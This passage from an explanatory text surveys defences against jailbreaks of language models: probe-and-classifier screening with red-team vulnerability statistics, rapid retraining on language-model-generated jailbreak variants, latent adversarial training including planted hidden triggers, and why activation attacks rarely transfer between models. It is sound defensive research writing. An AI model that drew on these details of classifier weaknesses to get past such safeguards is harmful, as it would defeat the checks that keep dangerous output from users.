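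Their main fix was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the computation required by having a smaller classifier screen every conversation and pass about 10% on to a larger one. In the final design, a probe does the screening. The probe is a linear classifier like the toy spam filter, except that it adds up weighted activations of the guarded model instead of weighted words. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

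The probe is hard to train because each conversation has only one label. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards treating those sentences as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and then weight the penalty at each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. For three positions with averaged scores of −2, −1 and 3, the weights are about 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.5%. The harmless beginning therefore has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still receives a large penalty.

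The final system passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the larger classifier works well because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores did. Anthropic had already used the same synthetic data to train low-compute classifiers of this kind. Its Alignment Science blog reported good results on stored attacks but warned against taking those results at face value without adaptive testing.

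The next table compares the four designs under human testing. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Costs are scaled so that the oldest system's is 100.

| Design | Computing cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
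| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the classifiers need less extra computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts it at about 1%, down from 23.7% in the 2025 version. Refusals fell less than Cunningham and colleagues' contrast between their 0.05% and the earlier 0.38% suggests, because the old design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison.

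The evidence on security is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. They made 198,000 attempts, which would have exposed 1.7 vulnerabilities on average at the rate for the design with two classifiers in sequence, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. This is better evidence that judging prompts and answers together helps, although the payments, questions and guarded models varied between tests.

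Stronger attackers may also break a defence that holds up in a paid programme. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with a smaller and a larger classifier, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Multiplying one observed attack

When testers or users find a new jailbreak, the designer has an example to learn from. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes watching for new jailbreaks and quickly retraining the classifier on them, partly because people have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of release.

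A single successful jailbreak is too little data for ordinary retraining. One method therefore gives the jailbreak to a language model, which summarises its strategy and writes similar attacks for other harmful requests. These variants simulate what the attacker, or an imitator, might try next, and the designer trains an input classifier on them together with harmless messages.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six known strategies and three language models, including GPT-4o. They used one example and 1,000 attempted variants for each strategy, and retraining reduced the success of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. Success fell by 93.6% for altered strategies that were not in the training data. They kept the classifier's refusal rate on harmless messages about the same by adjusting its threshold.

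Most of the benefit came from the variants. On average, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single example, compared with 1.3% when they used the 1,000 attempted variants. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block, worked well against the same strategies but much less well against the altered versions.

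The altered versions are unseen only in a limited sense, because each builds on a strategy the classifier has already learned. They are closer to a new spelling of "cheap" than to text moved into a picture. They also weren't adapted to the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system reacts may be able to exploit it.

Rapid retraining requires that the designer notice a successful attack and that the first success not be catastrophic, as in Barth and colleagues' proof about reactive defence. It therefore suits attacks that need a long series of answers better than attacks in which one answer does serious harm. To learn of new jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms, as it announced in May 2025 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. At first it limited these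 reports to information related to biological threats.

### Altering activations when no attack is known

Retraining on variants of an attack still requires somebody to find the original. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to remove that requirement by changing a network's activations during training. They reasoned that many different inputs may cause a failure through similar internal patterns, so a designer can disturb those patterns without knowing any of the inputs.

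Divide a network into two parts. The early layers f turn an input x into activations, and the later layers g turn the activations into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training solves

minimise over θ: Σ maximum over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, and L is the penalty for a wrong one. Each change δᵢ must stay within a size limit ε. The maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the most damaging change, and the minimum represents the designer, who adjusts the network to reduce the damage. Latent adversarial training moves the change to the activations:

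minimise over θ: Σ maximum over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

This is a feature-level attack, so some of the altered activations may not correspond to any real input. The program keeps each activation within the range found in the current training batch, which excludes some implausible values but not impossible combinations. Casper and colleagues consider it useful to go beyond real inputs because doing so may cover failures that a search through inputs would miss. But the method does not guarantee protection against an unknown attack, which could move the activations further than ε allows.

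They compared the method with ordinary adversarial training and with random changes to activations. For text, ordinary adversarial training changed the numbers that represent words, because gradient methods can't change words directly. They also planted hidden triggers in each network to test whether later training that included none of the triggers would remove them.

For images, the researchers tested a ResNet-50 on 18 of Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks, none of which they had used in training. Each training run gave a different balance between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones, and the researchers plotted the best balances as a curve. All of these best balances came from latent adversarial training. For the held-out attacks, it improved the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The margin was the same for pasted-picture triggers,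 but only 1.5% for triggers that were everyday objects.

Most runs of ordinary adversarial training made the network more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training could help, and it did in some of the runs here. Training lasted only a single pass through the data, which may partly explain the difference.

The advantage was much smaller for text. In a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, latent training beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.1% on attacks written by people and by 1.0% on planted triggers. Latent training gave the best results mainly when the designer wanted to balance performance on ordinary text with performance on attacked text.

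The researchers also trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model, to stop producing undesirable text. Latent training did better on one dataset and about equally well on the other. Ordinary adversarial training was clearly better in only one experiment, which tested the removal of planted triggers on one of the datasets. In some runs, all three methods made a trigger more effective.

The image result is encouraging, but the held-out attacks may have influenced the choice of which layer to alter. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and compared accuracy on ordinary and attacked data, and they don't describe using a separate set of attacks for this comparison. They also found the method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and had no principled way to choose ε. They did not test the method against jailbreaks.

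*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how latent adversarial training changes a language model's internal representation of refusing a request, a behaviour more relevant to jailbreaks. It also describes a targeted version of the method that steers activations towards particular harmful behaviours. A clearer representation of refusal would not by itself show that fewer jailbreaks succeed. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues considered it unclear whether such methods could match safety classifiers against universal jailbreaks without other defences.

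### Whether an activation attack says anything about another model

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that a designer who finds a damaging change to one model's activations usually can't save work by reusing it on other models, although attacks on inputs can carry over. Their argument starts with two networks that give the same answer to every input but represent the inputs differently inside.

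Suppose that network A turns an input into the activations (2, 1) and multiplies them by the weights (3, 4). Its score is 6 + 4 = 10, and a score below 0 is an error. Network B turns the same input into (1, −2) and has the weights (4, −3), so its score is 4 + 6 = 10. B's activations are A's turned through a right angle, and its weights have turned with them, so the two scores agree for every input. (The numbers are invented.)

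Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. Suppose an attacker can change the activations by a distance of up to 3. The best attack on A adds (−1.8, −2.4), directly opposite to its weights, which lowers the score by 15 to −5. Adding the same numbers to B's activations changes its score by −7.2 + 7.2 = 0.

In general, if B's activations are Q⁻¹ times A's for some invertible matrix Q, B's weights must be Qᵀw to give the same answers, where w is the list of A's weights. An activation change δ then does equal harm to both networks only if

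w · (Qδ) = w · δ

Gupta and colleagues also calculated what happens if Q is a random rotation or reflection. The share of the harm that carries over from A to B averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√H, where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. The change is as likely to improve B's score as to lower it, and the chance that the effect on B is at least a tenth as large as on A is less than three in a billion.

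Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by random rotations, so they tested the idea on trained models. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting points. Attacks on the images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to make them. Attacks on activations worked much less well on other classifiers, although some changes to the first layer partly carried over.

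Activation attacks on language models also mostly failed on independently developed models. This evidence is weaker because the attacks varied a lot between runs, and because the researchers took the comparison with text attacks from earlier work on different models. In their own experiments on models that process both images and text, text attacks made for two models succeeded between 0 and 100% of the time on 14 others.

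The exception was a family of 13 versions of one Llama model, which the researchers had made by further training on three datasets. Activation attacks consistently carried over within this family. When two of its members received the same text, the average cosine similarity of their activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. A designer could therefore reasonably try an activation attack on other versions of the same model, but would have to search for a new attack on an unrelated model.

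This also explains why earlier feature-level attacks could transfer from one classifier to another when activation attacks don't. Two spam filters with the same vocabulary use the same entry for "cheap", but two separately trained networks have no shared list of features.

A model can still be vulnerable when an attack fails to transfer to it. In the example, adding (−2.4, 1.8) to B's activations lowers its score by 15, the same amount by which the best attack lowers A's. Latent adversarial training avoids the transfer problem because it computes new changes for the model it is training. But it assumes that resistance to altered activations will also protect that model against real inputs, and Gupta and colleagues did not test this assumption.

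A designer also cannot compare two models simply by applying equally large activation changes to each. If A's activations were twice as large and its weights half as large, it would give the same answer to every input, but the most damaging activation change of length 3 would lower its score by only 7.5. The score would stay above the error line, at 2.5, so A would seem more secure even though any attack on its inputs would work exactly as before.
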